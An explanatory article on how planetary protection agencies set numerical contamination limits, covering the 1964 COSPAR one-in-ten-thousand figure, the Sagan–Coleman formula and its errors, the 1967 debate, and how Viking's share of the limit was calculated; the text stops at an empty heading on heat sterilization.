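# Numerical contamination limits in planetary protection

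## What planetary protection limits, and how a probability can be set without observed cases

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying life between worlds. Forward contamination means carrying life from Earth to another world, such as bacteria inside the wiring of a Mars lander. Backward contamination means bringing possible extraterrestrial life to Earth, most plausibly in rock and dust samples. Scientists began writing about the problem in the late 1950s, and the first international numerical limits date from 1964.

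Landers have almost certainly carried live microbes to Mars, since the rules allow some. But nobody has observed Earth life growing on another world, or alien life arriving on Earth. Space agencies still set numerical limits on the probability of each, most often one in ten thousand per mission.

### From the treaty to the cleanroom

The legal basis is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article IX, states must explore other worlds in a way that avoids "their harmful contamination" and adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. They must adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. The article contains no numerical limit and no definition of harm. Article VI extends the duty to private companies, which governments must authorize and continually supervise.

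The numbers come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. COSPAR (2026) describes its planetary protection policy as a voluntary standard without legal force, maintained to guide compliance with the treaty. A panel of agency representatives and scientists reviews new research and recommends changes, and COSPAR's governing bodies decide whether to adopt them. On 29 September 2026, the panel endorsed a further update to the Mars rules (Cowing, 2026).

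A COSPAR limit binds a mission only once an agency has written it into its own rules. At the European Space Agency (ESA), according to Stoll (2026) in *2025 ESF MSR study*, agency policy commits missions to the COSPAR guidelines, a European engineering standard turns the guidelines into requirements, and each project tailors those requirements to its spacecraft. The American counterpart is NASA's *Implementing Planetary Protection Requirements for Space Flight* (2022), which applies to contractors only as far as their contracts cite it. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, trace how the objective of controlling harmful contamination becomes a limit of 500,000 bacterial spores for an ordinary Mars lander, and how that limit becomes an instruction to bake a rover's wiring harness at 150 °C for 25 hours. For crewed missions,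 they give a question mark in place of a number.

COSPAR's policy aims to protect the scientific search for life and its chemical origins, and to protect Earth from whatever a spacecraft brings back. COSPAR and NASA take the treaty's phrase "harmful contamination" to mean harm to research, as the National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) pointed out, although the phrase could also mean harm to alien organisms and their habitats. A forward limit therefore protects the results of future experiments. This is why it can have an end date, and why a lander that looks for living organisms has to be cleaner than one that studies rocks.

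### What each number limits

The rules set numerical limits on the probability of an event, the number of spores, and the release of a particle.

| What the number limits | Value | Where it applies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a live Earth organism reaches a place where it could multiply | below 1 in 10,000 | Icy worlds, over 1,000 years; Mars landers that use a calculation in place of a spore count | COSPAR; NASA |
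| Chance that an orbiter or passing spacecraft hits Mars | 1 in 100 for 20 years after launch, then 5 in 100 up to year 50 | Mars orbiters and flybys that do not meet the spore limit | COSPAR |
| Spores on the landed spacecraft | 500,000 | Mars landers | COSPAR |
| Chance that an unsterilized Martian particle escapes on Earth | 1 in 1,000,000 over 100 years | ESA sample-return missions | Stoll |

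These limits can't be ranked by size because they apply to different events. The one-in-a-million limit covers the escape of a particle that may well be sterile dust, while the one-in-ten-thousand limit covers a live organism reaching a place that suits it. The impact limit for Mars orbiters is looser than both, but most crashes would leave nothing growing.

Limiting the probability of one event also limits the probability of any event that requires it. The Open University's *Introduction to Planetary Protection* gives the example of JUICE, a European mission to Jupiter's moons. Its team held the chance of hitting the moon Europa to one in ten thousand. Since the spacecraft cannot contaminate Europa's ocean without first hitting Europa, the chance of contaminating the ocean had to be lower still. Showing that the spacecraft was unlikely to contaminate the ocean would not have shown that it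 was unlikely to hit Europa.

The meaning of "contamination" varies between documents. NASA limits the introduction of a viable organism into an environment where it could replicate. In the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), contamination happens only if the organisms go on to reproduce. The difference matters a great deal on Mars but hardly at all for an ocean, because analysts usually set the chance of growth in liquid water at 1. The calculations for the Viking landers of the 1970s, re-examined in DiNicola's *Modeling the Forward Probability of Contamination (PC)* (2026), used a one-in-a-million chance of growth for a spore that had survived the trip and escaped from the spacecraft.

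The spore limit applies to the state of the hardware, not to a probability. Spores are dormant forms that some bacteria produce under stress. To count them, technicians sample the spacecraft, heat the sample to 80 °C for 15 minutes to kill less hardy microbes, and see how many colonies grow on a nutrient plate in 72 hours. Viking's planners chose spores as an indicator because they withstand harsh conditions and heat sterilization. The test is a poor measure of the whole bioburden, meaning all the living microbes on or in a spacecraft. About 99 percent of microbes in nature do not readily grow in a laboratory, and the National Research Council inferred in 2012 that the count almost certainly underestimates the true total by a factor of at least 100.

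Engineers express sterilization in log reductions, each of which is a tenfold cut. A four-log reduction leaves one microbe in ten thousand, so it takes 300,000 spores down to 30, the limit for a Mars lander that searches for life. Under COSPAR's rules, the team calculates the final number from a spore count taken before the treatment and the treatment's known killing power. Measuring it directly would be nearly hopeless, because the corresponding density in NASA's standard is 0.03 spores per square metre, and a technician would have to sample more than thirty square metres to expect to find one spore.

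The spore limit still implies a probability. NASA lets an ordinary Mars lander comply either by carrying no more than 500,000 spores or through an analysis that puts the chance of contamination below one in ten thousand. These two options are equally strict only if each counted spore, together with the uncounted microbes it represents, has about a one-in-five-billion chance of contaminating Mars. The National Research Council pointed out in 2006 that anyone who sets both a cleanliness level and an acceptable probability of contamination implicitly assumes a value for the chance of growth.

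### A probability with no frequency behind it

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but planetary protection has no observed cases of contamination to count. *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment* (Doran and Olson-Francis) lists more than 60 attempted missions to Mars and only 10 successful soft landings. Even if all ten landing sites were certified free of growing Earth life, that record would exclude only contamination probabilities above about 26 percent per landing, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a figure of one in ten thousand by observation alone would take about 30,000 consecutive clean landings.

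The probability in a planetary protection analysis is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly an informed person should expect the event given a model and expert judgment. Analysts estimate it by breaking the event into steps. Microbes must be aboard at launch, survive the flight, reach the surface, escape from the hardware and find somewhere to grow. Analysts assign each step a number and, in the simplest version, the Sagan–Coleman formula of 1965, multiply the numbers together, as Conley (2022) explains in *Coleman-Sagan Equation*.

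Some of these numbers are much better supported than others. The National Research Council judged in 2006 that past crashes could inform the chance of impact and that engineering models could supply the chance of release. It found little scientific basis for the probability of growth, and estimates published between 1964 and 1978 had differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Because the factors are multiplied together, a disagreement of that size changes the result by the same ratio. Where data are missing, agencies turn to panels of specialists. *Protecting ocean worlds* (2022) describes how experts met in 2018 to examine the biological and environmental inputs to the risk model for NASA's Europa Clipper spacecraft, including space radiation and the rate at which Europa's surface turns over.

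For icy worlds, COSPAR requires conservative estimates of poorly known parameters. This is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the result an upper bound on the probability the analyst actually believes, and nobody knows how far apart the two are. If an analyst makes each of five factors ten times too pessimistic, their product is 100,000 times too high. Meeting the limit under such a calculation is reassuring as long as the inputs really are pessimistic, but a mission may fail only because of the combined safety margins.

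The simple formula computes the expected number of microbes that cause contamination, which differs from the probability of contamination. Let N be the number of microbes and s the chance that any one of them completes the whole chain. The expected number of successes is N × s. The chance of at least one success, if the microbes' outcomes are independent, is 1 − (1 − s)^N, the form that DiNicola gives for the survival term in the Europa Clipper model. When N × s is small, the two are almost equal. For example, ten thousand microbes with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance each give about 0.0001 either way. A million microbes with a one-in-a-million chance each give an expected number of 1 but a probability of 63 percent, and three million give an expected number of 3, which cannot be a probability.

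The expected number of microbes delivered and the probability of contamination diverge at much lower values when the microbes either all arrive or all fail to arrive. For example, a spacecraft might have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of crashing into a moon, and a crash would deliver 1,000 live microbes to water in which they could grow. The expected number delivered is 0.1, while the probability of contamination is one in ten thousand. Cleaning off half the microbes would halve the expected number but leave the probability unchanged.

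### Repeated missions and the period of biological exploration

A planet's total contamination risk depends on the number of missions as well as the limit for each one. In 1969 COSPAR set a programme limit of one in a thousand on the chance of contaminating a planet over the whole period of its exploration, and spacefaring nations received shares of it. The same figure remains the default in the 2026 policy where no other number applies.

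If each of n missions carries an independent chance p of contamination, the chance that at least one of them contaminates the planet is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in ten thousand:

- 10 missions give 0.09995 percent, which uses up a programme limit of one in a thousand
- 100 missions give 0.995 percent, or about one in a hundred
- 1,000 missions give about 9.5 percent

Independence is a strong assumption when p is a degree of belief, because much of the uncertainty is about the planet and is shared by every mission. Suppose analysts think there is a 1 percent chance that Mars is hospitable to Earth microbes, and that on a hospitable Mars each mission would have a 1 percent chance of contaminating it. Each mission then carries a risk of one in ten thousand, as before, but a hundred missions carry a total risk of 0.63 percent instead of the 0.995 percent given by the formula. Shared uncertainty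 of this kind lowers the total, so the formula overestimates the risk, which is the safer error. Because the uncertainty is shared, one discovery about Mars could change the estimate for every past and future mission.

The number of missions depends on how long the protection lasts. COSPAR calls this the period of biological exploration, during which a world is to stay uncontaminated so that scientists can look for its own life. For icy worlds such as Europa, the 2026 policy sets it at 1,000 years from the start of the twenty-first century. The National Research Council also chose a millennium in 2012 and called the choice arbitrary. A century seemed too short when missions to the outer planets take decades, and ten thousand years seemed too long given how long civilizations last. The council considered 1,000 years consistent with a limit of one in ten thousand per mission so long as each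 body receives no more than one mission a decade, reasoning that the number of missions multiplied by the limit must be less than one. This test is very weak. A hundred missions would carry a total risk of about 1 percent, ten times COSPAR's default, and a product of exactly one would mean a 63 percent chance of contamination.

For Mars, the policy defines the period as 50 years from a spacecraft's launch, though a separate passage on calculations says it lasts at least 50 years from arrival. Planners in the 1960s assumed a finite campaign. A 1965 plan assumed 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments, and in 1969 COSPAR adopted a fixed window from 1968 to 1988. The present 50-year period restarts with every launch, which makes a programme limit hard to apply because the number of missions that have to share the one-in-a-thousand limit is never fixed.

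Doran and Olson-Francis have asked whether the period of biological exploration for Mars needs revision. COSPAR's panel had discussed the question but had not yet reached consensus. They trace the original period, which was set in 1969 to end in 1988, to an expectation of about a hundred missions in twenty years. Around 24 missions have so far reached Mars or its vicinity, about a quarter of the number expected.

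## The 1964 limit for Mars and the Sagan–Coleman formula

In October 1959 Abe Silverstein, NASA's director of space flight programs, ordered engineers to sterilize any payload that might hit another world. Taken literally, this initial rule required them to kill or remove every microbe aboard. According to *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), an official NASA history of planetary protection, the agency soon found this prohibitively difficult. Even hospital sterilization leaves some organisms alive, and harsher treatment could ruin the electronics. Since a few microbes might survive, someone had to decide what probability of survival was acceptable.

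In July 1962, L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of NASA's planetary spacecraft, circulated a report at a NASA conference. He estimated that the best sterilization methods then available could cut the chance of a surviving microbe to one in ten thousand, and the participants adopted this as a goal for planetary flights. That same year, the Space Science Board, a panel of scientists advising the government, recommended the same figure for the chance of an accidental impact by an unsterilized flyby spacecraft.

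Jaffe also worked out how the limit should vary between planets. Tests under simulated Martian conditions had convinced him that a microbe released on Mars would almost certainly grow, so for Mars he applied the limit of one in ten thousand to the release itself. He put the chance of suitable conditions on Venus at one in a thousand. He divided one in ten thousand by this figure and so allowed a mission a one-in-ten chance of releasing live organisms into the Venusian atmosphere. He had worked back from a tolerable chance of contaminating the planet to a tolerable chance of releasing a microbe. Carl Sagan, an astronomer, and Sidney Coleman, a physicist, then did the same for a whole programme of missions.

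### Working back from 1,200 experiments

Sagan and Coleman published their analysis in May 1965 as *Spacecraft Sterilization Standards and Contamination of Mars*, a year after a COSPAR study group had used it in Florence. They wanted scientists to complete 1,200 successful biological experiments on Mars, with 99.9 percent confidence that the planet would still be uncontaminated when the last experiment ended. They calculated how clean each lander had to be to meet that goal.

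Their inputs appear in *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which a NASA contractor wrote after a meeting in Atlanta in December 1965.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that Mars is still uncontaminated when the experiments end | 0.999 |
| N | Successful experiments wanted | 1,200 |
| q | Average number of experiments per lander | 20 |
| Pe × Pl | Chance that an experiment works as designed, times the chance that conditions on Mars suit its design | 0.1 |
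| Pt | Chance that a lander performs its engineering functions after touchdown | 0.9 |
| Pm | Chance that one organism on the surface survives, grows and spreads | 0.01 |
| n | Number of flybys and orbiters | 30 |
| σ | Average number of live organisms that one lander leaves on the surface | to be found |
| Pi | Chance that one flyby or orbiter hits Mars by accident | to be found |

The calculation starts with the number of landings, L. Each landing yields 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 successful experiments on average, so 1,200 successes require about 667 landings.

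Each landing leaves σ live organisms on the surface, and each organism has a chance Pm of contaminating the planet, so one landing contaminates Mars with a probability of about σ × Pm. The model treats any accidental impact by an unsterilized flyby or orbiter as certain contamination, which gives each of those missions a risk of Pi. If the missions are independent, the chance that Mars comes through all of them clean is

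p = (1 − σ × Pm)^L × (1 − Pi)^n

Because every one of these risks is tiny, taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L × σ × Pm + n × Pi ≈ ln(1/p)

With p at 0.999, the right-hand side is 0.0010005, almost exactly the one-in-a-thousand chance of failure that Sagan and Coleman accepted. They allotted half of it to the landers and half to the flybys and orbiters. For the landers, 667 × σ × 0.01 = 0.0005, so σ is 0.000075, or about one live organism per 13,000 landings. For the other missions, 30 × Pi = 0.0005, so each may have at most about a one-in-60,000 chance of hitting Mars.

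The choice to split the allowance equally mattered fairly little, since giving the landers all of it would only have doubled σ. The growth probability mattered far more, because σ is inversely proportional to it and nobody had measured it.

Later analysts dropped the count of experiments and wrote the risk of a single mission as a product. The version in the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* is

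Pc = N0 × R × PS × PI × PR × Pg

Here Pc is the probability of contamination, N0 is the number of microbes aboard before sterilization, and R is the fraction that survives sterilization. PS is the chance that a microbe survives the flight, PI is the chance that the spacecraft hits the surface, PR is the chance that the microbe gets out of the hardware, and Pg is the probability of growth. The product of N0, R, PS, PI and PR corresponds to σ in the 1965 model, and Pg corresponds to Pm. Analysts split or merge the factors differently from study to study.

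Sagan and Coleman derived their limit from how much science they wanted to finish and how much risk of spoiling it they would accept. The product form is easier to use, but it contains neither quantity. An analyst can use it to check whether a mission meets a limit on Pc, but has to get the limit itself from another source.

### A slip with logarithms and 740 launches

Sagan and Coleman instead published a σ of about 2 in 10,000 and a Pi of about 4 in 100,000, both more than twice the correct values. The critique traced the error to their use of base-10 logarithms where the formula calls for natural logarithms. The two differ by a factor of about 2.3, which accounts for both discrepancies after rounding. Sagan and Coleman seem to have applied the factor in the wrong direction, because simply using the base-10 logarithm of 1/p would have made both answers smaller.

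A factor of 2.3 is negligible next to the uncertainty in the growth probability, but it changes how COSPAR's limit compares with the calculation behind it. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is stricter than the published 2 in 10,000 but slightly looser than the 0.75 in 10,000 that the inputs actually give.

The number of landers was a much bigger problem. If nine launches in ten end in a successful landing, 667 landings require about 740 launches. COSPAR's study group had roughly a decade in mind, and launch windows to Mars open about every 26 months, so each window would have needed some 150 landers. The number of landers was also inconsistent with the model's 30 flybys and orbiters. A lander travels to Mars on an unsterilized carrier spacecraft that might itself hit the planet, so there should have been about as many unsterilized vehicles as landers.

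COSPAR's own limits imply much the same programme. The critique works backwards from the limit of one in ten thousand per lander, using a growth probability of 0.01 and half the total risk, and gets 555 lander launches. The same calculation with COSPAR's limit on accidental impacts, 3 in 100,000, gives only about 17 flybys and orbiters.

The 1965 plan that the National Academies attribute to Sagan and Coleman had only 60 landers, so they probably did not mean to assume hundreds. With 20 experiments each, 60 landers would carry 1,200 experiments to Mars, but only about 108 of those experiments would work at the model's success rates. The most likely explanation is that 1,200 was originally the number of experiments flown, but the formula used it as the number that had to succeed.

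The critique then uses 30 landers, to match the 30 other missions, and assumes that all of them land successfully. The allowed value of σ becomes 0.0005 ÷ (30 × 0.01) = 0.0017, or about 2 in 1,000. Steg and Cornell, two statisticians at Florida State University, got nearly the same figure, 1.86 in 1,000, from the same model with 30 missions in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars* (1969). Cutting the number of landings from 667 to 30 made the limit about 22 times looser.

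Changing the growth probability as well changes the result further. Jaffe had put it close to 1. By 1969 the estimate had fallen to one in a thousand, which Schalkowsky, Hall and Kline (1969) called conservative in *Potential Effects of Recent Findings on Spacecraft Sterilization Requirements*. The table keeps the landers' total risk at 0.0005 and varies only these two inputs.

| Landings | Growth probability | Allowed average release per landing |
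|---|---|---|
| 667 | 1 | 1 organism in 1.3 million landings |
| 667 | 0.01 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 1 in 600 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 1 in 60 |

Each of these inputs had informed supporters during the 1960s, and the results differ by a factor of more than 20,000. That range includes one in ten thousand, but also one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand.

The critique's main complaint was that any limit on the chance of a surviving organism had little practical value unless the people setting it also considered how engineers would meet it. It did not ask COSPAR to adopt 2 in 1,000. Nobody can measure a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a survivor, so engineers calculate it as N0 × 10^(−t/D), where N0 is the initial number of microbes, t is the heating time and D is the time that kills nine-tenths of the microbes at a given temperature. Engineers can choose t, but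 they have to estimate N0 and D.

The rules ignored a link between those estimates and the growth probability, Pm. Laboratories measured D by heating spores and then trying to revive them in a nutrient medium, and different media gave different survival times. If spores are revived in a rich broth, the matching Pm for Mars is the chance that a heat-damaged spore finds something equivalent to that broth on the Martian surface. If a planner takes D and Pm from different sets of assumptions, the resulting product is meaningless.

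To show how little the microbe count mattered, the author imagined a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil. At two million spores per gram, it would carry about two trillion spores. Heating it for 15 times D would cut that to an expected 0.002 spores, the 2 in 1,000 that a 30-lander programme allows. An ordinary lander could get the same treatment without clean rooms or microbe counts. This is a persuasive argument against spending money on precise counts, because the count is multiplied by other factors that are guesses. It is weaker as a sterilization plan, since the longer heating might damage the hardware.

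### What COSPAR resolved in 1964 and 1966

The study group that met in Florence in May 1964 had nine members, under Carl-Göran Hedén of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. Four were Americans, Sagan among them, and the others came from France, Belgium, Britain and the Soviet Union. According to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), every member except the Soviet microbiologist A. A. Imshenetskii, who was ill, gave a best estimate of each parameter in the formula. The group calculated the resulting values of σ, discussed them, and repeated the process until it settled on one in ten thousand. Some of its inputs differed from those of Sagan and Coleman.

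COSPAR's executive council accepted the result as part of Resolution 26. Damaged scans and conflicting later papers have caused some confusion about what each number applied to, but the legible quotations in NASA's history and the National Academies' account agree.

| Year | Event limited | Highest probability | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | A live organism is aboard | 1 in 10,000 | Each spacecraft meant to land or enter an atmosphere |
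| 1964 | The spacecraft hits the planet by accident | 3 in 100,000 | Each unsterilized flyby or orbiter |
| 1966 | Earth life contaminates the planet | 1 in 1,000 | All missions during the period of biological exploration |

The last row is the programme limit, which COSPAR's subcommittee on planetary quarantine recommended in May 1966. NASA wrote the same figure into a policy directive in September 1967, and COSPAR formally agreed to it in 1969. Histories date the limit differently depending on which step they use. For example, the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) describes COSPAR as replacing an "interim" 1964 framework with the new policy in 1967.

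Steg and Cornell gave the international limit on the probability of a live organism aboard a spacecraft as one in a thousand, citing a 1967 paper by the biologist Norman Horowitz and two colleagues. Neither of the two histories contains such a limit. Steg and Cornell may have applied the programme figure to the wrong event, although Sagan and colleagues mentioned that COSPAR had revised the Florence value after 1964. The resolution COSPAR adopted in 1964 set the limit at one in ten thousand.

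The 1966 limit of one in a thousand clearly comes from the 1965 model. It equals 1 − p when p is 0.999, the value that Sagan and his co-authors called their "commitment" to keeping Mars clean. Any reader could change that input in the model, but as a programme limit it became policy, and analysts derived the required cleanliness of each lander from it.

Schalkowsky and colleagues showed how the limit was derived a few years later. They divided the total tolerated risk to Mars, one in a thousand, equally among 100 flights, which allows each flight a one-in-100,000 chance of contaminating the planet. Dividing that chance by a growth probability of one in a thousand gives an allowed average release of 0.01 live organisms per landing. This is a hundred times the Florence value of σ, although the total tolerated risk was the same.

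### An organism aboard and a contaminated planet

The 1964 resolution set a limit of one in ten thousand on the chance that a live organism was aboard the spacecraft. Today's rules apply the same limit to a much later event, in which the organism reaches a place where it can multiply or, in some definitions, multiplies there.

In the Sagan–Coleman model, the chance of contamination from one lander equals the chance that an organism is aboard, times the chance that it is released, times the chance that it grows and spreads. The Florence group knew so little about release over several decades that it made no allowance for microbes staying trapped in the hardware, in effect setting the chance of release at 1. With a growth probability of 0.01, the 1964 limit held the chance of contamination to one in a million per lander, which is a hundred times stricter than a limit of one in ten thousand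 on contamination itself.

Over the 667 landings in the original calculation, the 1964 limit gives a total contamination risk of about 0.07 percent, within the 0.1 percent that Sagan and Coleman accepted. A limit of one in ten thousand per landing would have given about 6.5 percent.

The factor of a hundred comes entirely from the assumed probability of growth. If a released microbe would almost certainly grow, as Jaffe assumed, the two limits are the same. With the one-in-a-million chance of growth that the Viking analysts later used, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an organism aboard would mean at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of contamination. NASA's current definition also covers events only up to the organism's arrival, so the old and new limits differ only by the part of Pm that covers what happens afterward, and the real gap may be smaller than a hundredfold.

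Some official accounts omit this distinction. In the September 2026 directive that Cowing published, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered a return to the "original" limit of one in ten thousand per mission. He described it as a limit on exposing another world to Earth life that could survive and proliferate. COSPAR did set that number in 1964, but the event he described was attached to it later.

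### The dispute of 1967

Two papers in *Science* challenged the COSPAR standard in 1967. Horowitz and his colleagues argued that microbes sealed inside a spacecraft had an extremely small chance of getting out, and that any that did had a negligible chance of reproducing on Mars. If so, cleaning the outer surfaces would be enough, and missions could carry far more microbes. Bruce Murray and his colleagues argued that Soviet spacecraft might already have brought microbes to Mars, so American standards could be relaxed.

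The growth argument had a large effect on how many organisms the formula allowed a lander to release. With 30 landings and a growth probability of one in a million, the limit is about 17 live organisms per landing, which engineers could meet without baking the inside of the lander.

Sagan and colleagues replied to both papers in June 1967. They objected that Horowitz's group, in considering the release of microbes, had largely assumed an intact landing. They put the chance of a crash on the first missions at probably at least one in ten, and a crash at several kilometres per second would pulverize the spacecraft. Even an intact lander might break up slowly, since a few decades on Mars would expose it to about 14,000 temperature swings of 100 degrees. They were unwilling to treat a combined risk of one in a hundred as zero when so much was at stake.

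The argument over wind shows how thin the evidence was. Horowitz's group had calculated that the maximum wind speed on Mars was 80 to 160 km/h, and that setting sand grains rolling required 145 to 250 km/h. They concluded that the wind was probably too weak to wear a lander open. Sagan and his co-authors pointed out that the ranges overlap, and that both calculations were so uncertain that the results were effectively identical. They added that astronomers had often seen yellow clouds on Mars that looked very much like windblown dust.

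They argued that the model's value of 0.01 for growth might be too low. The average Martian surface is hostile, but mission planners would send landers to the wettest and warmest places. Later experiments would go to the same places, so growth there would do the most damage to science. Laboratory work in Sagan's group suggested that thin films of liquid water formed on Martian mornings in the tropics, and other experiments had shown microbes growing with only 15 minutes of liquid water a day. If a single microbe divided once a month and nothing else limited growth, its descendants could populate Martian soil as densely as microbes populate Earth's within a decade. They offered this example only to illustrate how serious a mistake could be.

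Sagan and his co-authors argued more generally that if planners want the chance of contamination to be one in a thousand and can tolerate being wrong by a factor of 100, they need to know the chances of release and growth to about the same precision. Sagan's group believed that the uncertainty was at least that large for every point Horowitz's group had raised, and wrote that in such a situation the burden of proof "must fall on those advocating a relaxation of standards".

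This is a reasonable rule when a mistake cannot be undone and more evidence is on the way, but it doesn't support one in ten thousand in particular. It would equally have justified keeping any other limit already in force, such as one in a thousand if the Florence group had chosen that in 1964. The group had put the same poorly known quantities into its own formula. If even one of them was uncertain by a factor of 100 in each direction, the calculation was compatible with anything from one in a hundred to one in a million.

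Scientific opinion later moved towards Horowitz's view on the probability of growth. In 1978, a National Research Council committee concluded that this probability was one in ten million or lower everywhere on Mars, but it chose its values subjectively, and they too were debated.

Sagan and his co-authors answered Murray's argument more briefly. If the chance of contaminating Mars was negligible, as Horowitz claimed, then the Soviet probe Zond 2 had not contaminated it, and the two papers could not both be right. If the chance was significant, one careless mission did not justify more. They compared this to a dry forest, where one person's match may go out and the next person's may start a fire. They conceded that protecting Mars was worth less if it might already be contaminated, but only in proportion to the chance that it was, so a small chance would justify only a small reduction in effort.

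Both sides argued about the probability of contamination and gave little attention to the science that might be lost by preventing it. Steg and Cornell tried to include that loss. Stricter sterilization, they noted, might delay the programme while engineers made the equipment withstand it, leaving time for fewer robotic missions before astronauts arrived with their own microbes. In one version of their model, the data from 30 equally valuable missions are worth 100 units, and contaminating Mars is a loss of 100 units. With no delay, the expected loss is 19.42 units if each lander has a one-in-a-hundred chance of carrying a live organism, and 19.00 units if the chance is one in ten thousand. Nearly all of that loss comes from ordinary mission failures. The stricter limit reduces the expected loss by 0.42 units, but losing a single mission to delay would increase it by 2.7 units.

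Steg and Cornell concluded that the standard might be too strict if meeting it delayed the programme. Their conclusion depends on the value they put on an uncontaminated Mars. When they made that value ten times higher, the level at which it was best to stop delaying became about ten times stricter. Sagan and Coleman had made a similar value judgment when they chose 99.9 percent, but their formula did not include the cost of meeting that standard.

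### Three accounts of where the number came from

Officials and scientists have given three different explanations of COSPAR's choice of one in ten thousand.

Sagan and colleagues wrote in 1967 that the limit "represented the best opinion" of the study group's members, and that the group had reached it by estimating every parameter and calculating the result. This is the best evidence of what happened in Florence, because Sagan was there and wrote within about three years, and the journal that published his paper with Coleman also reported that the group had used their framework with slightly different values. However, Sagan was defending the limit at the time, and he and his co-authors gave the procedure and the final figure but not the individual estimates.

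The National Research Council wrote in its 2012 study of icy worlds that the historical literature does not record COSPAR's rationale. Its committee could not find a quantitative justification either and called the standard "apparently arbitrary". The committee kept the number because it was conservative and earlier missions had managed to comply. Given the 1967 account, the claim that no rationale is on record goes too far, but without the group's estimates nobody can repeat the calculation or say which inputs produced one in ten thousand.

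Isaacman's 2026 directive gives the simplest explanation, that COSPAR based the threshold "simply" on the limits of dry-heat sterilization at the time. Jaffe's work partly supports this. The figure he presented in 1962 estimated what the best sterilization could achieve, and American planners had made it their goal almost two years before Florence. But Isaacman's explanation leaves out the study group's calculation.

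These accounts can be reconciled. The Americans arrived in Florence already using a goal of one in ten thousand at home, as an estimate of what engineers could achieve. The group then made a calculation imprecise enough to support almost any nearby round number, discussed the results, and settled on the same figure. The existing goal seems likely to have influenced the members' estimates or when they stopped revising them, but there is no direct evidence of this.

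When the limit should change depends on which account is right. If it reflects the best available sterilization, it should become stricter as sterilization improves, unless the benefit stops being worth the cost, but if it was derived from a planned number of experiments, it should become looser when fewer landers fly. For the 10 successful soft landings made so far, with every other input unchanged, the Sagan–Coleman formula allows a one-in-200 chance of releasing a live organism per landing, fifty times COSPAR's 1964 limit.

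## Viking: dividing the limit among missions and sterilizing by heat

COSPAR's programme limit of one in a thousand covered all nations' missions to Mars combined, so engineers needed to know a lander's share of the limit before they could design the lander to meet it. NASA calculated this share for Viking, a pair of spacecraft it launched in 1975. Each spacecraft consisted of an orbiter and a lander, and each lander carried instruments for finding living microbes in Martian soil.

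*The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (Harrison and North, 1973) described the division as a hierarchy of decisions. COSPAR set a limit for the programme, NASA's planetary quarantine officer set one for each mission, and contractors chose the trajectory, orbit and sterilization treatment that would meet the mission limit most efficiently. Harrison and North were decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute, and their paper became the most thorough criticism of the calculation at the bottom of this hierarchy.

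### From the programme limit to a share for each launch

| Covered by the limit | Highest probability of contaminating Mars | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| All nations' missions | 1 in 1,000 | COSPAR |
| All American missions | 0.44 in 1,000 | COSPAR |
| One Viking launch | 1 in 10,000 | NASA's quarantine officer |
| One source of contamination on Viking | A fraction of 1 in 10,000 | The Viking project |

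*A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) gives the American share and attributes it to a COSPAR resolution. The figure for Viking appears in a list of mission limits in *Planetary Quarantine*, which Hall published while working at NASA headquarters. The two launches together used a fifth of the world's allowance for Mars and about 45 percent of the American share. At that rate the United States could have launched four such spacecraft in total.

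Viking's limit was ten times the equal share of one in 100,000 that Schalkowsky, Hall and Kline had calculated for a programme of 100 flights. It was also more than twice the limit of 4.5 in 100,000 for Mariner 4, a flyby launched in 1964. Hall nevertheless wrote that NASA's method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers, because a spacecraft that only has to miss the planet can often comply through reliable guidance, without expensive decontamination. The quarantine officer had to forecast how many missions would fly before he could give any of them a share, and Barengoltz and colleagues later listed this dependence on forecasts among the system's weaknesses.

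Each project then divided its own limit among the ways it might contaminate the planet. An early example is the scheme in *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model* (Chamberlain, 1967) for a Mars mission that was planned for 1973 but never flew. Chamberlain drew a branching diagram of possible failures, with spaces in each box for the allowed and estimated probabilities. These failures included a rocket stage hitting Mars, a meteorite smashing the orbiter, and microbes drifting down in the gas from the attitude thrusters.

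Because the probabilities are so small, the project can add them up and keep the sum within its limit. This does not address failures missing from the diagram, and Chamberlain conceded that the chance of having overlooked an important one might well exceed the small allowance for it. He also thought that testing such small probabilities would take far too long and cost too much. He believed the model could not prove that a mission met its limit, but that the project should still try to meet it.

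According to Wolfson (1977), in *Post-Viking Planetary Protection Requirements Study*, Viking's engineers assumed that any large unsterilized object, such as the rocket's upper stage or the orbiter, would contaminate Mars if it hit the planet. They made sure that a hit was sufficiently unlikely, and did not estimate whether anything would grow. The probability of growth mattered a great deal for the lander, because it was going to touch the surface.

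NASA took that probability from the Space Science Board. Hall reports that in July 1970 the Board recommended a value of one in ten thousand and admitted that it reflected incomplete knowledge of Mars. The National Academies' *Excerpts from the 1978 Report* also traces NASA's policy on growth to a Board report, dated December 1970. The Viking calculations that DiNicola re-examined used one in a million. The most likely explanation is that NASA lowered the value after 1970, since the Board had expected to revise it as data came in.

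If the lander were allotted the whole mission limit, it could release on average one live organism at a growth probability of one in ten thousand, or a hundred at a growth probability of one in a million.

### Thirty hours at 112 °C

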